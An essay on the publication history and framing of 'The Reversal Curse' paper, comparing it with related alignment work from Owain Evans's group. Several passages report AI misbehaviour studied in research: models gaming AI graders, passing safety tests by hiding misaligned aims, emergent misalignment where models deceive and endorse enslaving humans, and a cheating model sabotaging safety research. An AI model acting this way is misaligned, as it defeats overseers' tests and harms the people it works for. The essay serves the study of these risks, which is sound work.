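"The Reversal Curse" doesn't credit any of these changes to a reviewer. It thanks 17 people by name for comments and critiques, including Roger Grosse, whose group had found the same effect, and several alignment researchers. The best clue to where a change came from is whether somebody had already asked for it in public.

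### Changes that match public criticism

The clearest match is the phrase about logical deduction, which the LessWrong commenter with the red apple example had attacked. In the final abstract, Berglund and colleagues mention deduction only to say that models "can deduce the reverse relationship" if the fact is in the prompt. But their discussion of related work still makes the claim that started the argument, describing "an apparent logical inconsistency in LLM knowledge" on the grounds that the reversed statements are logically equivalent to the originals.

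The revision removed a useful caveat. The old abstract ended by saying that GPT-4's gap between parents and children was a failure "that we hypothesize is caused by the Reversal Curse". That wording was the only sign in the abstract that the GPT-4 result was weaker evidence than the experiments with invented people. Without it, the two GPT-4 scores come directly after the fine-tuning results, and a reader will assume that they show the same thing just as firmly. Only the part of the sentence about logic was objectionable, so the revision could have cut that part and kept the caveat.

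The sentence about facts in the prompt had been in the introduction from the start. Even so, Evans had to explain the point to Marcus, The Decoder's writer muddled it, and a forum reader worked it out by himself. Moving the sentence into the abstract required no new evidence and put it where most readers would see it.

The new example was probably a response to the Language Log reader who counted chancellors from 1871. A reviewer could have made the same complaint, but a machine-learning reviewer seems unlikely to check that. The new example also misspells the cosmonaut's name. The abstract in the proceedings spells it correctly in the training sentence but as "Tershkova" in the answer, which would be marked wrong under the exact-match scoring in the paper's main experiment.

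Citing Allen-Zhu and Li needed no critic, because their paper came out a few days after the preprint.

### Changes that look like a reviewer's

The two additional runs look more like the result of formal review. Reviewers of a negative result ask whether the model would still fail with more data or another training method, and each run tests one of these. LessWrong readers also had doubts about the training, but theirs were more fundamental. One commenter told Berglund and colleagues that the main experiment showed the limits of fine-tuning rather than the limits of the model. The commenter argued that a large pretrained model has already learned that "Who is Daphne Barrington?" is a question about nobody in particular, and that fine-tuning has to override this as well as teach the new fact, so it should work better on smaller and weaker models.

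The evidence is against this explanation. Smaller models did no better at reversal, and the largest GPT-3 could easily name an invented person when the question followed the order of the training text. But the commenter's more general point still holds, because neither new run is closer to pretraining than the earlier experiments.

A reviewer might also question whether the finding was new. A LessWrong commenter had wondered about the effect since reading about it in the paper on ROME, a 2022 method for changing a single fact in a model by altering its weights. Kevin Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME, had noted that its edits work in one direction, so changing a fact both ways takes two edits. The final paper cites work on model editing as independent support. It also explains that the experiments use fine-tuning on invented facts instead because fine-tuning is closer to how a model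 learns facts in pretraining, and invented facts don't have to displace anything the model already knows.

Moving the instruction experiment into the main text helped with both audiences. It gave machine-learning reviewers a third data set, which shows that the failure isn't limited to names and descriptions, and it gave alignment readers a link to the team's work on situational awareness. The models also got more help than in the main experiment. For 1,000 of the 1,100 instructions, the training data also included a worked example of the question and its answer, so a model could learn that it was supposed to obey the instructions. On the other 100, the best answer-first score was still 5%, about what a model without the fine-tuning could get by giving plausible answers.

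### What review left alone

The ICLR version still uses Tom Cruise as the example in its abstract, although the team regretted that choice and had months to replace him with another family. They may have kept him because many people knew the paper by that example, or because they thought the average over 1,573 pairs mattered more than any one pair.

The paper also doesn't establish why GPT-4 failed, though it suggests a way to find out under future work. Other researchers had already searched the pretraining data of two open models, GPT-J and Bloom, for every mention of a given person or thing. With those records, someone could find facts that occur in only one order and ask the model about them in the other. This test would use counts from known training data instead of a guess about GPT-4's. A reviewer could reasonably have insisted on it, though it was a much bigger job than another fine-tuning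 run.

### From conference to *Nature*

One of Evans's later papers also went to a journal, and its title changed more. Jan Betley and colleagues posted *Emergent Misalignment: Narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs* in February 2025 and presented it that summer at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In January 2026 *Nature* published a version titled *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

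The label "emergent misalignment" has moved from the title to the abstract. The most likely reason is *Nature*'s house style, under which titles don't normally include acronyms, abbreviations or punctuation, so a catchy name followed by a colon won't fit. The reversal curse paper would have needed a new title too, because its title has an acronym, a colon and four quotation marks. The change improved the emergent misalignment title, because the *Nature* version mentions the narrow training in plain words.

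The two abstracts share a central claim and the same examples, in which the model asserts that AI should enslave humans, gives malicious advice and deceives. In the preprint's abstract, the team also described two experiments that narrow down the cause. In one, the effect went away when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In the other, the team made the model misbehave only when a trigger was present. The *Nature* abstract omits both experiments but includes a rate, with misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases, and mentions follow-up studies, many of them by other groups.

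That is a fair trade for a general reader, who wants to know how big the effect is and whether anyone else has seen it. A researcher loses something, because the security-class experiment is the best short argument that the code's apparent purpose matters as well as the code itself. The journal version is also more explicit about safety. The preprint's abstract began with a surprising result about alignment, written for readers who already knew the word, while the journal version begins with the safety of widely used models and ends with a call for a more mature science of alignment.

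The later version came eleven months after the first, so it could draw on those follow-up studies, which no conference reviewer could have asked for in the spring of 2025. But the delay also let the term "emergent misalignment" become well established before *Nature* took it out of the title.

*Nature* published the subliminal learning paper in April 2026. The preprint's full title was *Subliminal Learning: Language models transmit behavioral traits via hidden signals in data*. The subtitle is a complete sentence that makes sense without knowing the label, and it leaves out the misleading word "subliminal". A subtitle like that can serve as the whole title if an editor rejects the first half.

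### Corrections that came too late

Peer review made the reversal curse paper's abstract more careful and probably prompted sturdier experiments, but it did little to change what people already believed. Two years after the team removed the phrase about deduction from its abstract, Ma and colleagues published a partial solution at ICLR 2026. Their abstract gives the reversal curse as an example of how language models can fail at "very simple logical reasoning". They may have reached that view independently, and the original paper's introduction still offers it. But the framing the team dropped from its abstract is now the standard way to introduce the problem.

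The old wording is also still in circulation. Links to the preprint lead to the latest version, but copies made in September 2023 don't update. The LessWrong post by Berglund and colleagues, the NeurIPS pages and the reprint on Language Log still have Olaf Scholz and both statements about logical deduction. The authors could correct only the LessWrong post themselves. Pasting in the new abstract with a line about what changed and why would take a few minutes.

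A fellow could avoid much of this by posting the preprint a month before the conference deadline instead of a week. The objection about the apple, the confusion about facts in the prompt and the doubts about fine-tuning all arrived within days. With three more weeks, the team could have addressed them in the submitted version, and the workshop pages would have had the better abstract too. Waiting to submit risks another group publishing first, but that is a reason to post the preprint early, and the team would have beaten Allen-Zhu and Li by a month.

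## Framing the result as model cognition or as safety

Like the LessWrong post, the ICLR version contains no safety argument. The word "safety" appears only in the names of two institutions, the UK AI Safety Institute (where Kaufmann worked) and the Center for AI Safety. "Situational awareness" appears once, in the reference list, in the full title of *Taken out of context*. Berglund and colleagues discuss possible harm only in a short appendix on privacy, where they explain that anyone can find the names of the celebrities' parents with a Google search.

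"The Reversal Curse" gives two reasons for caring about the result. It can be read as a failure of logical deduction or as a failure to pick up a pattern that is common in the training data. The ideas for future work are similar. One is to test other relations, such as whether a model that learns that the cup is on the table also learns that the table is under the cup. A machine-learning researcher could read the whole paper, including the appendices, without learning that it came out of a project on whether AI systems could cheat on safety tests. The closest thing to a hint is in the list of contributions, where the authors write that their earlier paper "inspired this line of research".

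### The argument the authors made elsewhere

They did have a safety argument. Evans gave a short version of it on LessWrong when Gwern questioned the point of the work. Besides the general question of what models can infer from their training data, he wanted to know how that ability relates to a model deceiving people or developing goals that nobody gave it. The full argument is in *Taken out of context*, where Berglund and colleagues describe how a safety test could fail without anyone noticing. It has four premises:

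1. The training data contain descriptions of safety tests, in papers, code and tweets.
2. A model taking a test can use those descriptions even though the prompt doesn't mention them.
3. The model knows that the descriptions apply to it.
4. The model has aims its developers don't want, and can plan far enough ahead to hide them until the test is over.

The team explained the premise about self-knowledge with an analogy in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He won't look for the medication until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

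The experiments in *Taken out of context* mainly test whether a model can use what it has read, and the paper says plainly that they did not test for bad aims or long-term planning. The reversal curse is relevant to the same question because it is an inference that models fail to make. Suppose every document about some test gives its name first and then describes it, as in "The Harbour test asks the model to book a boat for a suspicious customer." A model taking the test meets the suspicious customer first, so to recognise the test it has to get from the description to the name, which is the direction that fails. The reversal curse would hide only obscure tests from models, since people write about famous ones in both orders.

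In December 2023, Evans (2023), in *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a talk given while the paper was under review at ICLR, put the reversal curse into a larger argument. He asked what would follow if models turned out to be good at reasoning out of context, and what would follow if they turned out to be bad at it:

| | If models are good at it | If models are bad at it |
|---|---|---|
| New knowledge | They build it up silently, perhaps during training | They have to write out their reasoning to get it |
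| Harmful plans | Could form where nobody can read them | A monitor could read the plan and stop the model |
| Facts removed from the training data, such as how to build a weapon | They could guess these from what is left | Removal works |

The reversal curse is evidence for the right-hand column. Evans described two ways a model might reason silently. It could recall several facts when asked a question and combine them then, or it could combine them during training and store the conclusion. A model that drew conclusions as it learned should be able to get from "A is B" to "B is A", since that takes only one fact. The models' failure to do this suggests that they weren't drawing many conclusions during fine-tuning.

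The reversal curse doesn't show that models can't reason at all from facts they were trained on, because order may be a special difficulty. In the German-speaking chatbot experiment, the models could sometimes combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German", though they did much worse than when they needed only one of the two facts. They could combine them only when the team had paraphrased each fact many times. Evans suggested in the talk that the reversal curse was part of the reason the paraphrases were needed, since a model doesn't fully absorb a fact unless it is trained on it in several orders. On LessWrong, he had doubted that order alone could explain the need for them.

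He also reported a result from Allen-Zhu and Li. GPT-4 can give the birth years of people like George Orwell and Dwight Eisenhower. They asked it which of two such people was born first, without letting it write out any steps. When the birth years fell within a ten-year range, it did barely better than chance. When they fell between 1900 and 1950, it was right 71% of the time. A member of the audience objected that even the correct answers might not come from comparing dates, because the model may represent names from the same era similarly.

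In one less comforting result, the team fine-tuned a Llama model on statements that a certain trick wins high scores from AI graders, without ever showing it the trick. The model then used the trick 4% of the time, and once the team trained it to get high scores, the trick quickly became its usual behaviour. It never used the trick when told in the prompt that a human would do the grading.

Read as a safety result, the reversal curse is therefore mildly reassuring, because models in 2023 were worse at silent inference than many people had assumed. This would have been awkward to explain in a paper about a "curse", because it means the defect has a benefit that a cure would remove. The reassurance may also be out of date. In the reading list of *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans first recommends recent posts by Ryan Greenblatt on multi-step internal reasoning, which Evans calls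 "a notable update on past work".

### What alignment readers did with it

Some LessWrong readers found uses for the result that the text did not mention. The most developed came from the commenter who liked the post by Berglund and colleagues for exposing a limit of current models. The commenter compared a model's memory to a database. A tidy database stores a family's address once, and each person's record points to it. In a messier but faster design, every record has its own copy, so correcting one leaves the others wrong. The reversal curse suggests that models store facts in the messier way.

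This matters if you want to change how a model behaves in one narrow set of situations. If the model stores separate copies of each fact, it is probably easy to train it to act very differently in those situations and normally everywhere else. The commenter expected this to be harder in a model that stored each fact once, as a more advanced system might. An alignment technique that relies on separate copies may therefore stop working as models advance. You could test this by trying the technique on two models, one trained on facts in a single order and one trained on facts in both orders.

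Another reader thought the result counted against the popular view that language models simulate whatever kind of person would have written the text so far. A simulated person who had read that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* could easily say who composed it. Evans thought this was a good point. If that view is incomplete, getting a model to play a trustworthy character may tell you less than you would hope about what it knows and how it will behave.

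Other readers doubted that the work had much to do with alignment. One thought research on the deficiencies of current systems was interesting but unlikely to help predict future systems. This was too pessimistic on the narrow question of whether the flaw would last, since ordinary training still produced it in 2026.

Gwern made the strongest objection. He argued that if training on reversed text cured the problem, the finding would show little more than that models trained in both directions are smarter, and would suggest a small change in how developers prepare their data. The paper would then be "more an obscurely-framed capabilities result" than a contribution to safety. Training on reversed text has since mostly cured the problem, although models still don't infer an order that is missing from their training data.

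He also had a more general argument, which he called the Approximator's Counter. It applies to any paper that finds a flaw in a model by comparing it with an ideal:

1. An ideal reasoner that learned "A is B" would also know "B is A".
2. Language models don't.
3. Language models are very useful anyway.

Readers of the paper may conclude that the models are flawed. Gwern pointed out that they could just as well question the standard, since a flaw that does no practical harm "may simply disprove the value of that idealized standard". He thought harm would be hard to find, because models will learn the answers to reversed questions people care about from the training data, and getting the others wrong does no damage if nobody asks them. He allowed that the flaw could still matter if reversed questions were individually rare but common as a class, though he doubted they were. He found it more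 plausible that reversal might start to hold models back once they had learned to answer the easier questions, but he thought a large effect unlikely because people had been wrongly predicting such a limit for six years.

This argument works well against the reason for caring that "The Reversal Curse" gives in its introduction. Evans's reply, that a model doing original research will need facts it has seen only rarely, is decent, but it depends on a practical harm that nobody had measured. The argument doesn't affect the safety reason. Whether a model can work out that it is being tested matters even if failing to do so never inconveniences a user, and regardless of how an ideal reasoner would behave. The paper left out the safety reason, so Evans and his coauthors had to defend the weaker of their two reasons.

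### Two arguments about the framing

It is still possible that leaving it out was the right decision. The case that a neutral framing *widened* the value of the result for alignment goes like this:

1. Most machine-learning researchers skip papers about safety.
2. They will read the same result if the authors present it as a fact about how models learn.
3. Some of them will then study the underlying question of what models can infer from training data.
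4. Their answers will help alignment researchers, whatever their own motives.

The case that it *weakened* the value goes like this:

1. Readers take from a paper only what its text tells them.
2. This text describes a flaw, so the follow-up work will go into removing the flaw.
3. Sceptics will use the flaw to argue that language models are a dead end, which makes the risks look remote.
4. Alignment researchers will get little that they can use.

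Both arguments can be true, because a paper can reach thousands of extra readers and send most of them in an unhelpful direction. The value of the extra reach depends on what those readers did.

The reversal curse certainly found readers outside AI safety, including those of Language Log and Marginal Revolution. In *Leading Indicators of AI Danger*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution for a general AI audience, the host introduces Evans by listing papers that listeners have "likely heard of", starting with the reversal curse. They then discuss situational awareness and out-of-context reasoning. So the neutrally framed result helped bring an audience to the safety argument, although the authors had to make that argument elsewhere.

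The prediction about sceptics also came true, at least for a while. Marcus used the result to argue that AI needs new mechanisms, and one LessWrong reader wrote that the finding made language models look either more like "stochastic parrots" or much more alien than expected. Alignment researchers would probably endorse the alien description but worry about the parrot comparison, because it doesn't make the models sound dangerous. But Marcus had held his view for more than twenty years, and it is hard to say how many other people the paper moved towards it.

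### What the follow-up papers study

The best test of whether researchers took up the underlying question would be to draw twenty papers at random from those that cite the reversal curse, then count how many discuss alignment, safety or situational awareness and how many cite *Taken out of context*. Nobody seems to have published such a count. A rougher count, using only titles, covers fourteen papers: the five that Gwern listed on LessWrong in 2024, and nine from 2024 to 2026 on the cause, extent or cure of the curse.

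None of the fourteen main titles mentions alignment, safety or situational awareness. Six contain a word for a remedy, such as "mitigation", "breaking" or "nurse". Most of the others are about what causes the curse or how far it extends.

Titles are a crude measure. *Connecting the Dots*, which Evans's group wrote with safety in mind, would fail this test too. The sample also favours papers about the curse itself and misses any safety paper that brings it up in passing, so the true share of safety-minded citations is probably above zero. But the reasons that researchers give in the text point the same way as the titles:

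- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* justifies its subject by the need for factual accuracy. On one kind of reversed question, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%, and a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. The experiments also cover maths problems that a model has to work backwards.
- Golovneva and colleagues open their abstract with a surprising failure and end it with better performance.
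- Ma and colleagues, who devised the identity bridge, present the curse as a failure of very simple logical reasoning.

So the prediction that follow-up work would go into removing the flaw is roughly half right. Much of the work did, and nearly all the rest went into understanding the flaw, which is closer to what Evans wanted. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* has the subtitle *How Far Can Large Language Models Generalize?*, which is almost his general question without the safety motive.

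*Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* tests whether models can apply the basic rules of relations such as "equals" and "less than" to facts seen only in training. One of these rules is symmetry (if a = b, then b = a), which is the simplest form of the inference that fails in the reversal curse. The models mostly did better than chance but fell well short of reasoning consistently.

The difference may come from the training method, which adjusts only the embeddings of new symbols (the lists of numbers that represent them in the model). Training on "a = b" can therefore change only the embeddings of a and b, which the model also uses when b comes first. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model can store the fact in weights that work in only one direction.

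In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and Clive-Griffin look for the mechanism inside the model. Both groups use the phrase "out-of-context reasoning", which the reversal curse paper never uses in its argument. They most likely took it from *Taken out of context* or the work that followed it. This counts against the idea that the neutral paper led researchers to the deeper question, since these researchers reached it using the vocabulary of the safety papers.

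### The safety-framed paper from three weeks earlier

*Taken out of context* is the closest thing to a controlled comparison for the reversal curse paper. It has the same seven authors, plus Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI. It appeared on arXiv about three weeks earlier, and Evans announced both papers on Twitter.

| | *Taken out of context* | *The Reversal Curse* |
|---|---|---|
| How the abstract begins | With situational awareness | With a surprising failure to generalize |
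| Main result | Models can sometimes act on a description they have only read | Models can't reverse a fact they have only read |
| How reliable the effect is | Needs many paraphrases of each description | Survived everything the team tried |
| Venue | Preprint | ICLR 2024 |

dblp, a bibliography of computer science, lists the reversal curse as an ICLR paper. Its 2023 record for the earlier work by Berglund and colleagues gives only the preprint. This doesn't show that reviewers disliked the safety framing, since the team may never have submitted it to a conference.

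The reversal curse also attracted a stream of papers with its name in their titles. *Taken out of context* has nothing similar, partly because its title doesn't name anything. Total citations wouldn't settle which of the two did more for alignment, since a hundred papers that cite the curse to fix it would be little evidence of a contribution to safety. Looking at why people cite *Taken out of context* is more useful. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey of whether language models could be conscious, cites it under situational awareness and correctly describes its main finding, that a model can pass a test after training only on a description of it. The survey also covers tests of situational awareness, including one with over 13,000 questions that Evans's group built and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Owain Evans*, presented at NeurIPS 2024.

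The earlier paper seems to have reached fewer people but conveyed more of the idea. Its framing was also easier to criticise, because the experiments test whether a model can imitate a fictional chatbot called Pangolin, which is far from testing whether a model knows what it is. The paper acknowledges this and describes out-of-context reasoning as a building block, but a sceptical reader could still feel that the abstract claimed more than the experiments showed. The reversal curse paper isn't open to this criticism because it makes no safety claims.

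Evans's group found a compromise. The abstract of *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, begins with dangerous knowledge and goes straight on to an experiment that a sceptic can check. The Alignment Forum post adds a section on the group's safety motivation. Three of the co-authors did the work in another fellowship, Astra, with Evans as mentor. Another co-author was Roger Grosse, whose group had found the reversal curse independently.

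### Results that contain the danger

The claim that machine-learning researchers skip safety papers looks weaker after 2025. The emergent misalignment preprint is openly about harmful behaviour, yet it was published at ICML and, in a later version, in *Nature*. *Owain Evans* credits it with prompting follow-up research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evans (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given two months after the preprint, that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in the model the team had first used, and that it also appeared in reasoning models.

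The subjects of the follow-up work show the difference from the reversal curse. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, argue that models pick up broad misbehaviour more readily than narrow misbehaviour. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Evans described an experiment at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. When the researchers had it help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of the interview mentions the opposite possibility, that training a model to behave well in one narrow area might make it behave well in general.

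All of this is safety research, and it would have been even if Betley and his colleagues had cut every sentence about risk from their paper. Studying emergent misalignment means studying models that behave harmfully, and a cure makes models safer. The reversal curse can be studied just as well without a safety motive, and a cure makes models more capable, which an extra paragraph about safety in the introduction would not have changed.

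Subliminal learning falls somewhere between the cognition and safety framings. Its best-known example is the harmless one about owls, but the paper also showed that misalignment could pass from one model to another in the same way. Readers who came for the owls also found the dangerous result, which makes it much harder to ignore than a comment on LessWrong.

It is less clear how widely these papers spread beyond the safety field. Emergent misalignment "made the rounds on AI x-risk social media", according to AXRP, a podcast about existential risk from AI, but a safety paper would be expected to reach that audience. The three companies that followed it up all employ safety teams. Publication in *Nature* and at ICML is better evidence of a wider readership, but it doesn't show that researchers with no interest in safety changed what they work on.

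LessWrong scores suggest that alignment readers did not mark the reversal curse down for its neutral framing. The Alignment Forum shows 125, apparently the score, beside the post by Berglund and colleagues. In a list of Evans's posts, one on models' awareness of their own learned behaviour has 130 points and one on introspection has 102, though both topics seem closer to alignment. Emergent misalignment got 328. The reversal curse post drew 74 comments, against 5 for the awareness post and 38 for the introspection post. Many of the 74 asked what the result meant, so the high count doesn't only reflect approval.

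### What else could explain the difference

Three other things could account for how far each paper spread. Simple results travel better than complicated ones. Evans had a larger following in 2025 than in 2023. Interest in AI safety probably grew over the same period, so an alarming title may have put off fewer people. Neither comparison rules out all three:

| Comparison | Simplicity of the result | Evans's following | Interest in safety |
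|---|---|---|---|
| *Taken out of context* and the reversal curse | Very different | The same | The same |
| The reversal curse and emergent misalignment | Similar | Larger for the later paper | Probably greater for the later paper |

In the first comparison, the neutral paper did better, but it was also far easier to explain. You can describe the reversal curse in one sentence, whereas explaining *Taken out of context* means first describing fictional companies, fictional chatbots and 300 paraphrases. In the second comparison, the two results were similarly simple and both spread, and the one with the safety framing spread at least as far. The comparisons suggest that simplicity mattered more than framing, but they don't prove it, because a bigger following and a friendlier climate might have helped emergent misalignment spread despite a safety framing that would have stopped it in 2023.

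If that is right, the neutral framing gained the team less than the widening argument assumes, because the result would probably have spread with a safety paragraph in it. The paragraph could have been short and gone in the discussion section, where it would not have changed the title, the abstract or the thread:

> We found this effect while studying whether a model could use descriptions of safety tests from its training data. Our results suggest that a model may not recognise a test if every document it has read about the test gives the name before the description. We have not tried this with real tests or larger models.

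A reviewer might have asked for evidence, but the paragraph ends with an admission that there is none. It would have answered the LessWrong reader who wanted to know which alignment concept the experiment was testing, and Marcus and others could at least have read the paper's own interpretation.

A safety framing alone probably wouldn't have changed what most follow-up papers were about. The team would have needed a safety experiment, and they already had most of one, since their third experiment trained models on instructions in two orders. They could have replaced the miscellaneous questions with descriptions of invented safety tests, some with the name first and some with the description first, then given the model a test and asked what it was called. Anyone trying to reproduce or fix the reversal curse would then have had to measure how well models recognise safety tests.
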